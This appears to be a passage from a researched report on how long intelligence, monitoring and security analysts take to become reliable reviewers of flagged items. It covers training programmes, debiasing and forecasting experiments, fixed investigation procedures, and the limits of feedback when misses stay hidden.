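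## How long intelligence and monitoring agencies take to train an analyst

Agencies that monitor nuclear tests, foreign communications and military threats describe training programmes that last from about three and a half months to three years. These figures come from course announcements and job notices. Agencies set these lengths according to budgets, staffing needs and what recruits already know, so the figures don't measure how long analysts take to become reliable.

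The work also varies in how much it resembles reviewing flags. Analysts at a nuclear-test monitoring centre in Vienna and at Canada's public health intelligence network start from software-generated lists. Language analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) work on intercepted messages. US Army intelligence analysts mostly combine reports into an assessment of what an enemy will do. Their work is less like reviewing flags, but researchers have tested them on the job as well as in training.

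### Correcting automatic event lists in Vienna

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs sensors around the world that record waves in the ground, sea and air, and others that test the air for radioactivity. The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software picks out signals that rise above the background at each station. It then calculates which signals at different stations could have come from the same event, and where and when that event happened. The software issues lists of events after about one, four and six hours, and analysts review the last list.

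The software lists some events that never happened, because it has combined unrelated signals. It may also split one large earthquake into several events or merge two events into one. Analysts delete the false events, fix the split and merged ones, correct the times at which signals arrived, and add signals and events that the software missed. The centre then supplies the corrected list, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, to the countries that have signed the treaty.

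A Vienna analyst can therefore catch some of the events the monitor misses, which an analyst who sees only alerts cannot do. Trainees also get far more practice at recognising real cases than a new mammogram reader does. Nuclear tests are extremely rare, but the analyst first decides whether an event of any kind took place, and earthquakes happen every day.

According to CTBTO's *Sixth International Data Centre training course completed* (2008), which was written before February 2002, five trainees spent six months on lectures and supervised work with experienced analysts. The organisation called them "fully qualified analysts" at the end, and four were about to return to Vienna as seismic analysts. The announcement includes no accuracy scores. Of the centre's 29 analysts and processing engineers, 18 had come through the training programme.

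By 2009 the course lasted three and a half months. CTBTO's *Maintaining its pool of analysts* describes ten trainees, five studying waves and five studying radioactivity. Some already worked at national data centres, including those of South Africa, China and Italy, so they may have had less to learn. The organisation may also have had different aims for the course. Without test results from both versions, nobody can tell whether the longer one produced better analysts.

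The 2009 account includes a small test of skill. Near the end of the course, a fireball, probably a meteorite, appeared over Johannesburg, and Linda Akromah, a South African trainee, used the Reviewed Event Bulletin to confirm that an event had occurred. Because the centre's analysts had already checked that bulletin, the episode shows that she could use their finished product, but not whether she would have recognised the event in the raw automatic list.

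One of the instructors that year, Misrak Fisseha, had taken the course ten years earlier and worked as an associate analyst before becoming a lead analyst. Her career suggests that the centre expects analysts to keep learning after the course.

The centre is unusually well placed to measure a trainee's accuracy. A trainee could work through the automatic list for a past day, and an instructor could compare the result with the bulletin that experienced analysts produced for that day. Real events are so plentiful that the trainee would soon reach the 72 needed for a rough estimate of a hit rate. But the bulletin is an imperfect reference judgement. A newer program, which analysts began using alongside the old one in 2018, finds some events that earlier manual review missed, and a trainee who spotted one of those would appear to have made a mistake.

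The newer program also recalculates its statistics every week from the events analysts accepted over a 60-day period. If analysts consistently misjudge one kind of event, the program could learn the same error, and its agreement with them would be weak evidence that either was right.

### Language analysts at the NSA

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and other signals. Its language analysts transcribe and translate this material, work out what it means, and report the important parts to policymakers and military leaders. An NSA job notice doesn't describe how computers select intercepts for analysts, so it is hard to tell how much of the job is judging flagged material.

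New analysts can enter a development programme that lasts up to three years. They complete four or five tours (temporary postings in different offices) and take classes in between, so each tour lasts at most about seven to nine months on average. An analyst near the end of the programme may have almost three years of training but only a few months of practice on the material they currently review.

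The programme does not teach a foreign language, and applicants need at least level 2 in both reading and listening on the Interagency Language Roundtable scale, a US government standard. A person at level 2 can understand straightforward language on everyday topics and routine work. Level 3 requires accurate understanding of formal and informal language on general social and professional topics. The three years in the programme do not include the years a recruit spent reaching level 2.

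Three years is also the usual gap between levels on the agency's career ladder. A recruit with a bachelor's degree can start at entry level with no experience, at "full performance" level with three years and at senior level with six. A recruit with a doctorate can start at full performance with no experience. These thresholds would be a poor estimate of time to reliability, though they may be sensible for hiring and pay, because a doctorate is unlikely to teach anyone which intercepted messages matter. The agency has an internal training standard and a list of competencies for language analysts, but the notice gives no figure for how accurately people work when they finish the programme.

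In 2004, the NSA had trouble getting its linguists into training. Renee Meyer, the agency's senior language authority, wrote in *Now You're Speaking My Language* (2004), the last of a series of internal articles, that 75% of military language analysts and 49% of civilian ones were below level 3 in reading and listening. She said their offices were too busy to release them for the classes that would have improved their work.

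The agency planned to hire 600 civilian linguists over five years, to add to the nearly 1,200 it had, so that others could be away for training. That was about one new post for every civilian analyst below level 3. Meyer also reported a recommendation for 785 more military posts. These figures are old, but they illustrate how an urgent workload can prolong training regardless of how fast people learn.

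They also describe only language ability. Meyer expected new computer-delivered tests to give civilian and military staff a single, reliable measure for the first time. A high score shows that an analyst can understand a conversation. Recognizing the rare conversation that deserves a report is a separate skill, although an analyst who misunderstands the words is unlikely to judge their importance correctly.

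### Reading the world's news for outbreaks

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network searches news in nine languages for signs of disease outbreaks and other threats to health. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021), the network's software collects about 7,000 articles a day. It removes duplicates, sorts articles into categories, translates them and scores them for relevance. About half of the articles collected never reach an analyst.

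Analysts review the remaining 3,500. They check translations where necessary, consider whether the source is credible, and publish 1,000 to 1,500 articles in a database. The most interesting go into a daily report for Canadian officials. If an article points to a possible international threat, the team may also send an alert to subscribers in Canada and abroad. Analysts ask whether the event is unusual, whether it could seriously affect public health, and whether it might spread across borders or lead to travel or trade restrictions.

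An analyst here applies at least three cut-offs, one each for the database, the daily report and alerts. A single accuracy score would combine them, even though an analyst might learn to discard irrelevant articles within weeks and still need years to recognise the rare one that calls for an alert.

The network had the equivalent of 12.2 full-time staff in 2020–21. If all of them had worked the same day and only read articles, each would have had about 290 to read, or roughly a minute and a half per article. But they worked in shifts and spent much of their time on the daily report, so most articles got less time than that.

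Staffing had fallen by about a third, from 16.4 full-time equivalents in 2010–11 to 10.9 in 2019–20. Two analysts had been at the network since before November 2004, and the panel found that analysts had become expert over the years at searching Factiva, the commercial news database that supplied most of the articles. But the network had phased out its technical adviser in 2017, which left analysts to cope with slow and unreliable software. Turnover among the managers above the team had also been high, and some senior managers could not explain what alerts were for.

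The panel made four recommendations about analysts' skills: individual development plans, more opportunities to work elsewhere in the organisation, a joint review of the skills the network would need, and a recruitment strategy that let long-serving analysts pass on their knowledge to newcomers. It also supported the analysts' wish for courses in public health and epidemiology. None of the recommendations sets a training period. Several analysts have medical degrees, and the team covers fields from nursing to toxicology. Because the network recruits much of the knowledge it needs, a newcomer's time in training would be a poor measure of how long the expertise took to acquire.

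In early 2019 managers also began requiring a vice-president to approve each alert, without giving written directions on how this should work. Written procedures in October 2020 moved approval back down to a director. An extra layer of approval can raise the whole organisation's threshold for issuing alerts, so a drop in alerts after such a change would be weak evidence about the analysts' skill.

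The closest thing to an accuracy check in the panel's account concerns COVID-19. An analyst noticed reports of an unexplained pneumonia on 30 December 2019, the same day that two other monitoring systems identified the outbreak. The analysts later searched the previous months' data for earlier signs they had missed and found none. Few teams look for their own misses, but this search covered only one outbreak, and the analysts were checking their own work. The team had also surveyed readers of the daily report in 2019, but satisfied readers cannot know what the analysts left out.

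### What RAND found when it tested US Army analysts

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied enlisted army intelligence analysts in training and on the job (Lytell, Straus and colleagues, 2017, *Assessing Competencies and Proficiency of Army Intelligence Analysts*). These soldiers analyse intelligence from all kinds of sources, including drones, radars and other sensors. They decide what an enemy is likely to do and where a commander should look for signs of it. Their initial course lasts 16 weeks and three days.

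The researchers interviewed 42 people and studied the course to find out what the job requires. They identified seven competencies: general mental ability, critical thinking and problem-solving, subject knowledge, communication, adaptability, open-mindedness and conscientiousness. They then measured mental ability with the armed forces' entrance test, critical thinking with a commercial multiple-choice test, and personality and "grit", or perseverance, with questionnaires. They did not measure subject knowledge, communication or adaptability separately.

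The sample began with 257 trainees in two classes that started in the autumn of 2014. The researchers wanted to test them again in their first posts, but the Army had sent them all over the world, and only 20 were available. The researchers therefore also recruited 60 other junior analysts at the same bases. They also tested 115 midgrade analysts, who had served for eight years on average and had come back for a seven-week leadership course.

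On the job, analysts had 90 minutes to complete a paper exercise adapted from the initial course. They read a scenario about an invented enemy, worked out two plans it might follow, and marked places to watch for evidence of each. Two graders, one a military intelligence officer, scored the plans for quality and the marked places for usefulness and feasibility. They also scored the exercise as a whole for "analytical points", which reflected deeper reasoning.

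Trainees who scored higher on entrance tests of mental ability got better grades and were more likely to graduate with their class. So were more conscientious trainees, although the link between conscientiousness and grades was weaker. About 30% of trainees did not graduate with their class. To pass, trainees needed at least 3 out of 5 on every test and assignment, within two attempts. The Army therefore assessed trainees before sending them to their units, but course grades don't measure hit rates or false-alarm rates on real material.

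Success on the job was much harder to predict. Neither mental ability nor critical thinking predicted any of the exercise scores. Lytell and colleagues compared all 11 possible predictors with four scores, and only four of the 44 results were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, when about two would be expected by chance. The researchers could compare course grades with exercise scores for 15 or fewer analysts. Grades correlated strongly (0.75) with whether an analyst produced two distinct, ranked plans, but hardly at all (−0.08) with analytical points.

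Experience had mixed effects too.

| | Junior analysts | Midgrade analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Average critical-thinking score | 20.0 (at the start of training) | 22.1 |
| Key tasks they said they could do unaided | 43% | 53% |
| Working time on duties other than intelligence | 72% | 69% |
| Share who attempted the exercise | 69% | 98% |
| Average analytical points, out of 15 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Midgrade analysts reasoned somewhat better by these measures, but junior analysts chose more useful places to watch. Both groups scored low overall. The higher critical-thinking scores might come from experience, or weaker thinkers might have left the Army before reaching the middle grades.

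The junior analysts with about four and a half months in post scored higher on the quality of their plans than both the juniors with about 20 months in post and the midgrade analysts. Lytell and colleagues suggest that the newer analysts had practised this sort of exercise more recently and that the others' skills had faded.

That is plausible, because most analysts rarely did the work they had trained for. On average, they performed 11% of their key tasks daily or weekly. They spent most of their time on base, where guard duty, vehicle maintenance, physical training and administration took up much of the day. If junior analysts spend 28% of their time on intelligence, they get the equivalent of about five and a half months of full-time practice in 20 months in post.

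But the comparison included only 15 newer analysts, and they had an advantage because they had seen the format recently and the researchers gave nobody the usual reference guides to symbols and terms. Someone who had forgotten a symbol could score badly but still do competent work with a guide. The graders also knew which analysts were junior and which were midgrade. The results had no consequences for the analysts, so some probably made little effort. The low scores may therefore understate what analysts could do. The junior average may also be too high, because the juniors who skipped the exercise were those who did intelligence tasks least often.

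The result is more a warning about calendar time than a measurement of how fast analysts learn or forget. The exercise also tested planning, so it cannot show how well these soldiers would separate real threats from harmless reports. At the time, the Army had proficiency standards for its linguists and pilots but none for these analysts, and RAND recommended that it set some. The Defense Department had introduced a voluntary certificate for intelligence analysts in 2015 that required passing a knowledge test.

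### How much of the training is about judgement

The training periods in the table cover very different things. An agency that hires people who already know the language or the science can run a shorter programme, even if its analysts learn to judge material no faster.

| Programme | Length | What recruits bring | What the programme covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna data centre | 6 months before 2002, 3.5 months in 2009 | In 2009, for some, a job at a national data centre | Science of the signals, analysis tools, supervised work |
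| NSA language analysts | Up to 3 years | Level 2 in a foreign language | Methods of analysis and reporting, classes, 4–5 tours |
| US Army initial course | 16 weeks, 3 days | A school diploma and a minimum aptitude score | Enemy analysis, maps and symbols, computer tools, security rules, briefing and writing |

The Army course is the easiest to break down by subject, because RAND published its ten main learning objectives. Two concern security, such as how to mark classified documents and inspect a weapons store. One covers writing and briefing, and another is a field exercise. Five teach a standard method for analysing a battlefield, along with background such as map reading and the history of Afghanistan. The tenth, which is the closest to deciding which reports matter, teaches soldiers to update their picture of the situation as messages arrive. The objectives may not take equal time,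 but the list suggests that using 16 weeks as an estimate of how long judgement takes to learn would include a lot of other teaching.

In principle, an agency could measure these parts separately by giving recruits two tests every month, with new items each time. One would cover language, subject knowledge, tools and rules, and in the other recruits would judge past items with known answers. Suppose a recruit passes the knowledge test after two months and reaches the accuracy standard after seven. The recruit might have needed the five months in between mainly to learn judgement, although the two kinds of learning overlap and some of it would have happened in the first two months. Testing a recruit who arrived with all the necessary knowledge would show more clearly how long judgement takes to learn. At 72 real cases per judgement test, seven monthly tests would use about 500.

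Intelligence agencies would have trouble finding that many cases with trustworthy answers. Lytell and colleagues point out that analysts seldom get objective feedback, and that a good warning can look wrong afterwards. If an analyst predicts an attack and the commander strengthens the defences, the enemy may call the attack off. The record then shows a warning and no attack, as it would after a false alarm. An archive built from known outcomes would therefore contain plenty of attacks that went ahead, but few that a correct warning prevented.

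Published figures do not fill the gap either. *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (National Academies, 2019) discusses how US intelligence agencies could choose better analysts, but says its committee did not know what percentage of existing analysts met expectations.

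## What training before the work changes

A course for new reviewers can teach rules, show examples of real and harmless cases, train reviewers to reason more carefully, or give them a fixed procedure. Most courses combine several of these, so the length of a course doesn't show which part improves judgement. Experiments that test one kind of teaching at a time are more useful for finding this out, although many used students or volunteers rather than working reviewers.

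### Knowing a rule and applying it

Agencies often design courses by asking experienced staff what newcomers need to know. Alexander, Doyal and colleagues (2013), in *Defining Expertise and Developing Training for All-Source Intelligence Analysts*, did this at the US Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center to find out what a new analyst would need to do the job without help 95% of the time. Experienced analysts listed about 110 kinds of knowledge and skill, and surveys of 141 people pointed to 55 gaps in training. The centre then built a six-week course for groups of 30. Because the surveys asked analysts to rate their own proficiency, they could show what people felt unprepared for but not which mistakes they made.

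People can also learn a rule and then fail to use it. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. Both taught people to avoid common errors of judgement, such as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. In the first experiment, scores on a test of knowledge of these errors rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 after the video, but only from 36 to 59 after the game. Yet the people who played the game made far fewer of the errors. A team that evaluates its training only with a quiz on the guidelines could therefore choose the less effective method.

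Reviewers may also apply a rule where it doesn't belong. At the Eindhoven security centre, one analyst dismissed an alert about a backdoor because the connection contained only ten packets of traffic, which was below 50. The centre had no such limit for this type of alert. Kersten and colleagues later learned that people there used 50 as a cut-off for a different attack, in which someone repeatedly guesses passwords. More detailed instructions could state where each rule applies, but many security centres already have written "playbooks" for particular kinds of attack. These go out of date or cover only general cases, so analysts use them less than their managers intended.

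### Learning from examples

Examples are better suited to teaching knowledge that people find hard to put into words. Morewedge and colleagues note that training can work very well when experts have to recognise a pattern and choose a response, as in weather forecasting, firefighting and chess. How well it works depends on how clear the feedback is, how often the outcome occurs, and how many things influence that outcome. Airport training software meets these conditions because it can show a screener hundreds of weapons and give the answer each time. The Canadian screeners who trained this way improved from year to year. A security centre that has only a few real attacks a year to learn from must create its training examples or borrow them.

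The Eindhoven centre gives new analysts two weeks of training. According to Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), this includes eight theory sessions, three of them on investigating alerts. They also practise on many kinds of alert while an experienced analyst comments on their work. Even with this much individual attention, the centre's new analysts made serious mistakes when researchers tested them.

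Practice sets can also lead trainees to call too many items real, because a useful set contains many more real cases than the ordinary queue and trainees may come to expect them. That could explain why the radiologists who recognised more cancers after a practice set also raised many more false alarms. A trainer could guard against this by ending the course with a long run of items in which real cases are as rare as they are at work.

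People who learn from examples may not recognise cases unlike those examples. If the final test reuses pictures from the course, trainees can pass it by remembering the pictures. A better test would include items from the course, new items of the same type, and items of a type the course left out. Suppose, for illustration, that a trainee recognises 90% of the familiar cases, 80% of the similar ones and 55% of the unfamiliar ones. If 20% of the real cases at work are familiar, 30% are similar and 50% are unfamiliar, the trainee's hit rate there will be about 70%, while a test of familiar items alone would suggest 90%. Estimating each of the three rates to within ten points would take about 72 real cases of each type, or 216 altogether.

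Skill often fails to carry over even between tasks that seem closely related. Weather forecasters estimate the chance of rain very well but are overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Doctors, like patients, change their preferred treatment when someone describes the same results as death rates instead of survival rates. Morewedge and colleagues argue that such failures happen because people don't notice that a new problem has the same structure as one they have learned to solve.

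### An hour on probability

One way to avoid this is to teach a general method of reasoning. Between 2011 and 2015, US intelligence agencies sponsored four forecasting tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as Russia testing a long-range missile by a certain date. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to either a course lasting less than an hour or no course. The course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, revise their estimates as evidence came in, average independent opinions and watch for common errors.

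The researchers scored each forecast by the squared distance between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = sum over the possible outcomes of (probability given − result)²

The result is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)², or 0.18. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

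Trained volunteers did better than untrained ones in all four tournaments, by 6% to 11%. For comparison, a forecaster who always gives about 68% to the outcome that occurs scores 0.20. Raising the 68% to 70% lowers the score to 0.18, a 10% improvement. The course therefore improved forecasts by the equivalent of roughly two percentage points. That gain is small, but the course takes only an hour per person.

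The trained group started each tournament ahead and was still ahead at the end, about eight to ten months later. Both groups became more accurate over that time, though some of this improvement must have come from fresh news as the deadlines approached. The course seems to have given people a better start without making them learn much faster. Volunteers who had practiced in an earlier tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

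The reason the course worked is less clear. In the first year, another course, on imagining best and worst cases, worked just as well. Trained volunteers also updated their forecasts more often that year, and people who did so were more accurate, so part of the benefit may have come from extra effort. In the fourth year, trained volunteers recorded which principles they had used, and those who compared an event with similar past events made better forecasts. Using principles about politics was not linked to better forecasts. But the volunteers chose which principles to apply to each question, so these records cannot show what caused the improvement.

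Reviewers can apply the question of how often similar events have happened by asking how often this kind of flag has proved real. That is sensible advice, but it would not have helped the two Eindhoven analysts who dismissed the Dridex alert, because they relied too heavily on that kind of past experience. Teaching people about rare cases may mainly make them require more evidence before they judge a case to be real, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

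### Practising against confirmation bias

The games that Morewedge and colleagues tested address the Dridex kind of mistake more directly. In one, the player searches for a missing neighbour and decides what to investigate and whom to believe. After each of three levels, the player learns which decisions were biased, gets advice on avoiding the bias, and solves practice problems with immediate answers. The advice includes looking for evidence that would prove a favourite theory wrong.

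The researchers tested people before the training, right after it, and two or three months later. About 240 people completed the training in each experiment, and roughly four in five of them took the final test. The table shows how far their overall bias scores fell from the first test.

| Training | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment (8 weeks) | 19% | 20% |
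| Game, second experiment (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment (12 weeks) | 26% | 19% |

The second experiment covered different errors, including anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number or fact one sees). The game's advantage was smaller in this experiment, and by the 12-week test it had fallen just short of statistical significance.

The first experiment also tested whether the lessons carried over to unfamiliar problems. It measured confirmation bias with six types of question, only three of which the game taught. Eight weeks later, players still did better than before the training on both the practised and unpractised types. After controlling for players' first scores, the researchers found no significant difference between the two. This is encouraging because memorised answers would help only with the practised types.

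Everyone in these experiments received some training, so we can't tell how much of the fall in bias, if any, came from taking similar tests three times. The comparison between the game and the video avoids this problem, but the game was longer and more interactive, so its advantage could come from the extra time, the practice or the personal feedback.

### Does the improvement reach the job?

Critics of such training argue that people correct their errors in a laboratory because the test prompts them to, and that they get no such prompt at work. They also worry that training could make people abandon shortcuts that usually serve them well. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested the first objection with 290 graduate students at a French business school. The students played the missing-neighbour game either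 before or after they solved a business case in class. The case was not on the course programme, a different teacher gave it, and nobody mentioned any connection with the game.

The students had to decide whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day. The expected prize money favoured racing, but engines had failed in some earlier races. One chart showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of the races without failures. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

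Most students in both groups wrongly chose to race, though the share was lower among trained students (59%) than untrained ones (72%). Sellier and colleagues summarise this as a 29% reduction, but those percentages give a relative reduction of 18%.

Students trained in whichever session they had signed up for, so the groups were not random. The trained students also scored higher on a short test of careful thinking, which could reflect the game or an earlier difference between the groups. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared students who had trained within three days before the case with those who trained within three days after it. The gap was larger in this comparison, at 48% against 73%, which makes it less likely that early volunteers were already better at such decisions.

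The evidence on how long the effect lasted is weaker. Among students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, compared with 57% of those who had trained within the previous 11 days and 72% of untrained students. The difference between the two trained groups could easily be due to chance. But so could the difference between the earlier-trained group and the untrained students, because only 57 students had trained that early.

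The case also had a single right answer, to withdraw, so training that made students more cautious would have produced the same result as training that made them reason better. The students' written explanations suggest that they did test their assumptions more thoroughly, but a second case, in which racing was right, would have distinguished the two effects. Evaluations of reviewer courses likewise need to count false alarms as well as hits.

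A classroom exercise also differs from a job. According to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, this was one field experiment, and other researchers need to repeat it in other settings.

### Comparing hypotheses, and correcting the answers afterwards

Intelligence agencies have their own method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, for resisting confirmation bias. An analyst lists all the plausible explanations, compares each piece of evidence with every explanation, and concentrates on evidence that counts against one. For a burst of network scanning, the list might include an attack, an authorised security test and a badly configured machine.

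US agencies expanded their teaching of this and similar methods after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken reports that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Training and Educating U.S. Intelligence Analysts* (2008) asked whether the agencies believed that the methods produced better analysis, or favoured them because formal methods are easy to teach and let them show overseers that something has changed. It argued against making the methods compulsory while there was so little evidence that they improved accuracy.

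In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) later ran a proper test with working analysts. One group was trained in the method and used it to estimate the probability of several hypotheses. Other analysts from the same intake did the same task without the training or any set method. The training did not make the estimates more accurate. This is the most direct evidence for the critics, because the participants were professionals and used the method soon after learning it. The method may lead people to count pieces of evidence when they should weigh them.

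Statistical corrections to the finished estimates proved more useful. One, a form of recalibration, makes an analyst's probabilities consistent with each other. If exactly one of three explanations must be true, their probabilities have to add up to 100%. If an analyst gives them 60%, 40% and 30%, a total of 130%, subtracting ten points from each corrects them to 50%, 30% and 20%. The other averages the estimates of several analysts, so that some of their errors cancel out. Mandel (2019) recommends that intelligence agencies look closely at both.

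Averaging could help reviewers too. If two equally good reviewers judge an item independently and someone averages the strength of their impressions, signal detection theory predicts that d′ rises by a factor of √2. Two reviewers with a d′ of 2.12 each would reach about 3.0 together. With a neutral criterion, their hit rate would rise from about 86% to 93% and their false-alarm rate would fall from 14% to 7%. The gain is smaller if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, and each item takes twice as much work. Recalibration takes less work, but applying the same correction to every yes-or-no estimate leaves the items in the same order, so it cannot help a reviewer who rates harmless items as more suspicious than real ones.

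### Giving analysts a fixed procedure

The strongest evidence from working reviewers concerns procedure. Kersten and colleagues tested a sequence of 13 checks in four stages at Eindhoven. One analyst drew it up by working through ten alerts, and two more senior colleagues tried it on other alerts and suggested changes until all three agreed. New analysts who learned it made the right decision in 92% of the cases that had a reference judgement, compared with 82% for those with only the usual training, and all of the improvement came from the real cases.

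The analysts' written reasons help explain the result. Those without the sequence typically dismissed an alert after a single check. The sequence gave the others more chances to come across contrary evidence, much as the racing students had to look at the second chart. These analysts still had to make their own decisions, and the sequence caused some mistakes. One analyst escalated an alert because a single piece of information was missing, even though almost everything else correctly suggested that the alert was harmless.

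The experiment has limits besides its size and non-random groups. All the planted attacks involved malware, so the results may not apply to other attacks, such as password theft. Kersten and colleagues did not measure how long the checks took. They acknowledge that a manager would find it hard to make people follow the sequence outside an experiment.

In the 2025 study, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues recorded five analysts with about three months' experience as they talked through 400 investigations without being asked to follow the procedure. The analysts almost always looked at the traffic and the machine involved, but they checked what had triggered the alert in only 53% of investigations and considered related or earlier alerts in only 48%. One analyst switched between logs and checks on outside addresses eight times while working on a single alert. The results suggest that three months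 of practice had not made these analysts thorough. They are not necessarily independent evidence, because the alerts matched those of the 2023 experiment in number and type, and the five analysts may have been that experiment's comparison group.

The researchers then built the four stages into the centre's software. A panel beside each alert listed what to check, filled in some facts automatically and offered ready-made searches for others. About a year later, four new analysts, also with about three months' experience, used it on 18 of the same alerts. They checked the trigger every time. For real attacks, they considered related or earlier alerts in every investigation, compared with half of investigations without the software. They also took a median of 5.5 steps instead of 8.

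For harmless alerts, the software did not reduce the number of steps. Analysts sometimes kept looking for evidence after they had enough to dismiss the alert. Critics of training worry that it makes people lose useful shortcuts in this way. The study measured how analysts worked and what they looked at, so it cannot show whether they made more correct decisions.

Building the procedure into software may be more reliable than expecting people to remember it, but people have to keep using the software. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues mention tools that other researchers had developed with security centres, which stopped using them once the research ended. Neither Eindhoven study later removed the procedure to test whether analysts had learned it or were only following it.

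### A better start or a smaller spread

Training can bring new reviewers to the required accuracy sooner, or it can make a group of reviewers more alike without making the typical one any better. Both effects seem to appear in the scores from the 2023 experiment, in which each analyst judged 20 alerts that had a reference judgement.

| | Right decisions out of 20, by analyst | Average |
|---|---|---|
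| With the sequence | 18, 18, 18, 19, 19 | 18.4 |
| Without it | 14, 15, 17, 18, 18 | 16.4 |

The best analysts without the sequence did as well as the lowest scorers with it, so the sequence may mainly have helped people who would otherwise have done badly. But luck could explain the spread in the second row. If five analysts each had an 82% chance of being right on every alert, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.7, and the actual figure is 1.8. The higher average is better evidence than the smaller spread. Similarity among reviewers also has a drawback, because people who all follow the same steps may all miss the same attacks, which makes a second opinion less useful.

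Of the methods tested here, a fixed procedure has the strongest evidence for shortening the early phase. The five analysts who learned the procedure met, as a group, a standard of 75% hits with no more than 10% false alarms soon after joining, and the other group did not. The results don't show that each of the five was reliable, because none of them saw more than 11 real cases with a reference judgement and nobody tested whether their accuracy lasted.

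Practice on examples can also help reviewers start out better, but it may only move the early phase of learning into the training period, as a breast imaging fellowship probably does for radiologists. That still helps patients a great deal, because a supervisor checks the trainee's work for mistakes. An employer that pays for the training time saves less than it appears to.

The probability course and the games also gave people a better start, and some of the benefit lasted for months. Neither experiment involved judging flagged items, so these are promising additions to a course that a team should test on its own material. Even a moderate improvement could be worth having. The invented reviewer on the exponential learning curve starts with a 30% error rate and needs 59 working days to come within two points of the plateau. If training lowered the starting rate to 20% and changed nothing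 else, the reviewer would reach that point in about 44 days.

Teaching rules or hypothesis comparison on its own has weaker support. Such training can give reviewers a common vocabulary and make their reports easier for colleagues to compare, which helps somewhat when one person hands a case to another. But people who know the rules may not apply them, and the analysts who learned to compare hypotheses became no more accurate.

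## Feedback and coaching during the work

Reviewers learn the basics in training, but they learn most of what they know on the job. How much they learn depends on whether they find out which of their decisions were right. Reviewers of rare cases get little of this feedback, and most of it is about false alarms.

### When experience produces reliable judgement

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's quick judgement deserves trust. Kahneman had studied the flaws of such judgements, and Klein had studied the skill of people like firefighters. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. First, the work has to contain regular patterns, so that the same signs usually mean the same thing. Second, people need a chance to learn those patterns through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

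Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, because life-threatening infections in babies have early signs and a nurse soon learns whether the baby was ill. Some could recognise these infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock traders also find out quickly whether they were right, but public information contains no dependable signs of where a share price will go, so practice doesn't make them better at predicting it.

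Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted professions by whether their experienced members performed well. Photo interpreters and grain inspectors did, while intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists did not. The successful professions tended to have more predictable outcomes and better feedback. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor might judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. A security analyst could likewise become reliable at judging flags for network scans long before flags for stolen passwords, so a single estimate of when analysts become reliable may be far off for some kinds of flag.

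Reviewers can't judge their own progress by how certain they feel. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is weak. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. This infected them, so his hunches seemed to be correct.

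A queue of flags misleads reviewers less dramatically. When a reviewer dismisses an item, usually nothing more happens, and the reviewer can easily take this as confirmation that the dismissal was correct.

### Misses stay hidden

Most organisations investigate the items that reviewers escalate but not the ones they dismiss. This is selective verification, where the decision itself determines whether anyone checks it. Suppose that 1% of items are real, and that the cautious reviewer escalates 80% of the real items and 10% of the others.

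| Decision | Items out of 1,000 | Does the reviewer learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Escalates a real case | 8 | Yes |
| Escalates a harmless item | 99 | Yes |
| Dismisses a harmless item | 891 | No |
| Dismisses a real case | 2 | Only if the damage comes to light |

This reviewer gets feedback on 107 decisions and is told in 99 of them (93%) that the escalation was unnecessary. The natural response is to escalate less, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. The reviewer sees only the drop in false alarms and may reasonably conclude that practice is working.

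Rechecking dismissed items at random would reveal the misses, but slowly. With two real cases among 893 dismissals, a colleague would have to recheck about 447 items to find one. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 75 hours of work to give the reviewer one mistake to learn from.

Scarce feedback can also slow learning. If the invented reviewer who starts with a 30% error rate learns from every item, they get within two percentage points of the plateau after about 2,960 items, or 59 working days. If they get feedback on only one item in 20 and learn only from those items, they need about 59,000 items, or 1,180 working days, which is roughly five years.

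The assumption that people learn nothing from items without feedback is deliberately strict, since they do learn things like what ordinary traffic looks like or where to find a log. But people don't learn to recognise an attack by becoming familiar with harmless items, so the estimate is probably more accurate for hit rates than for false-alarm rates.

### People miss more when real cases are rare

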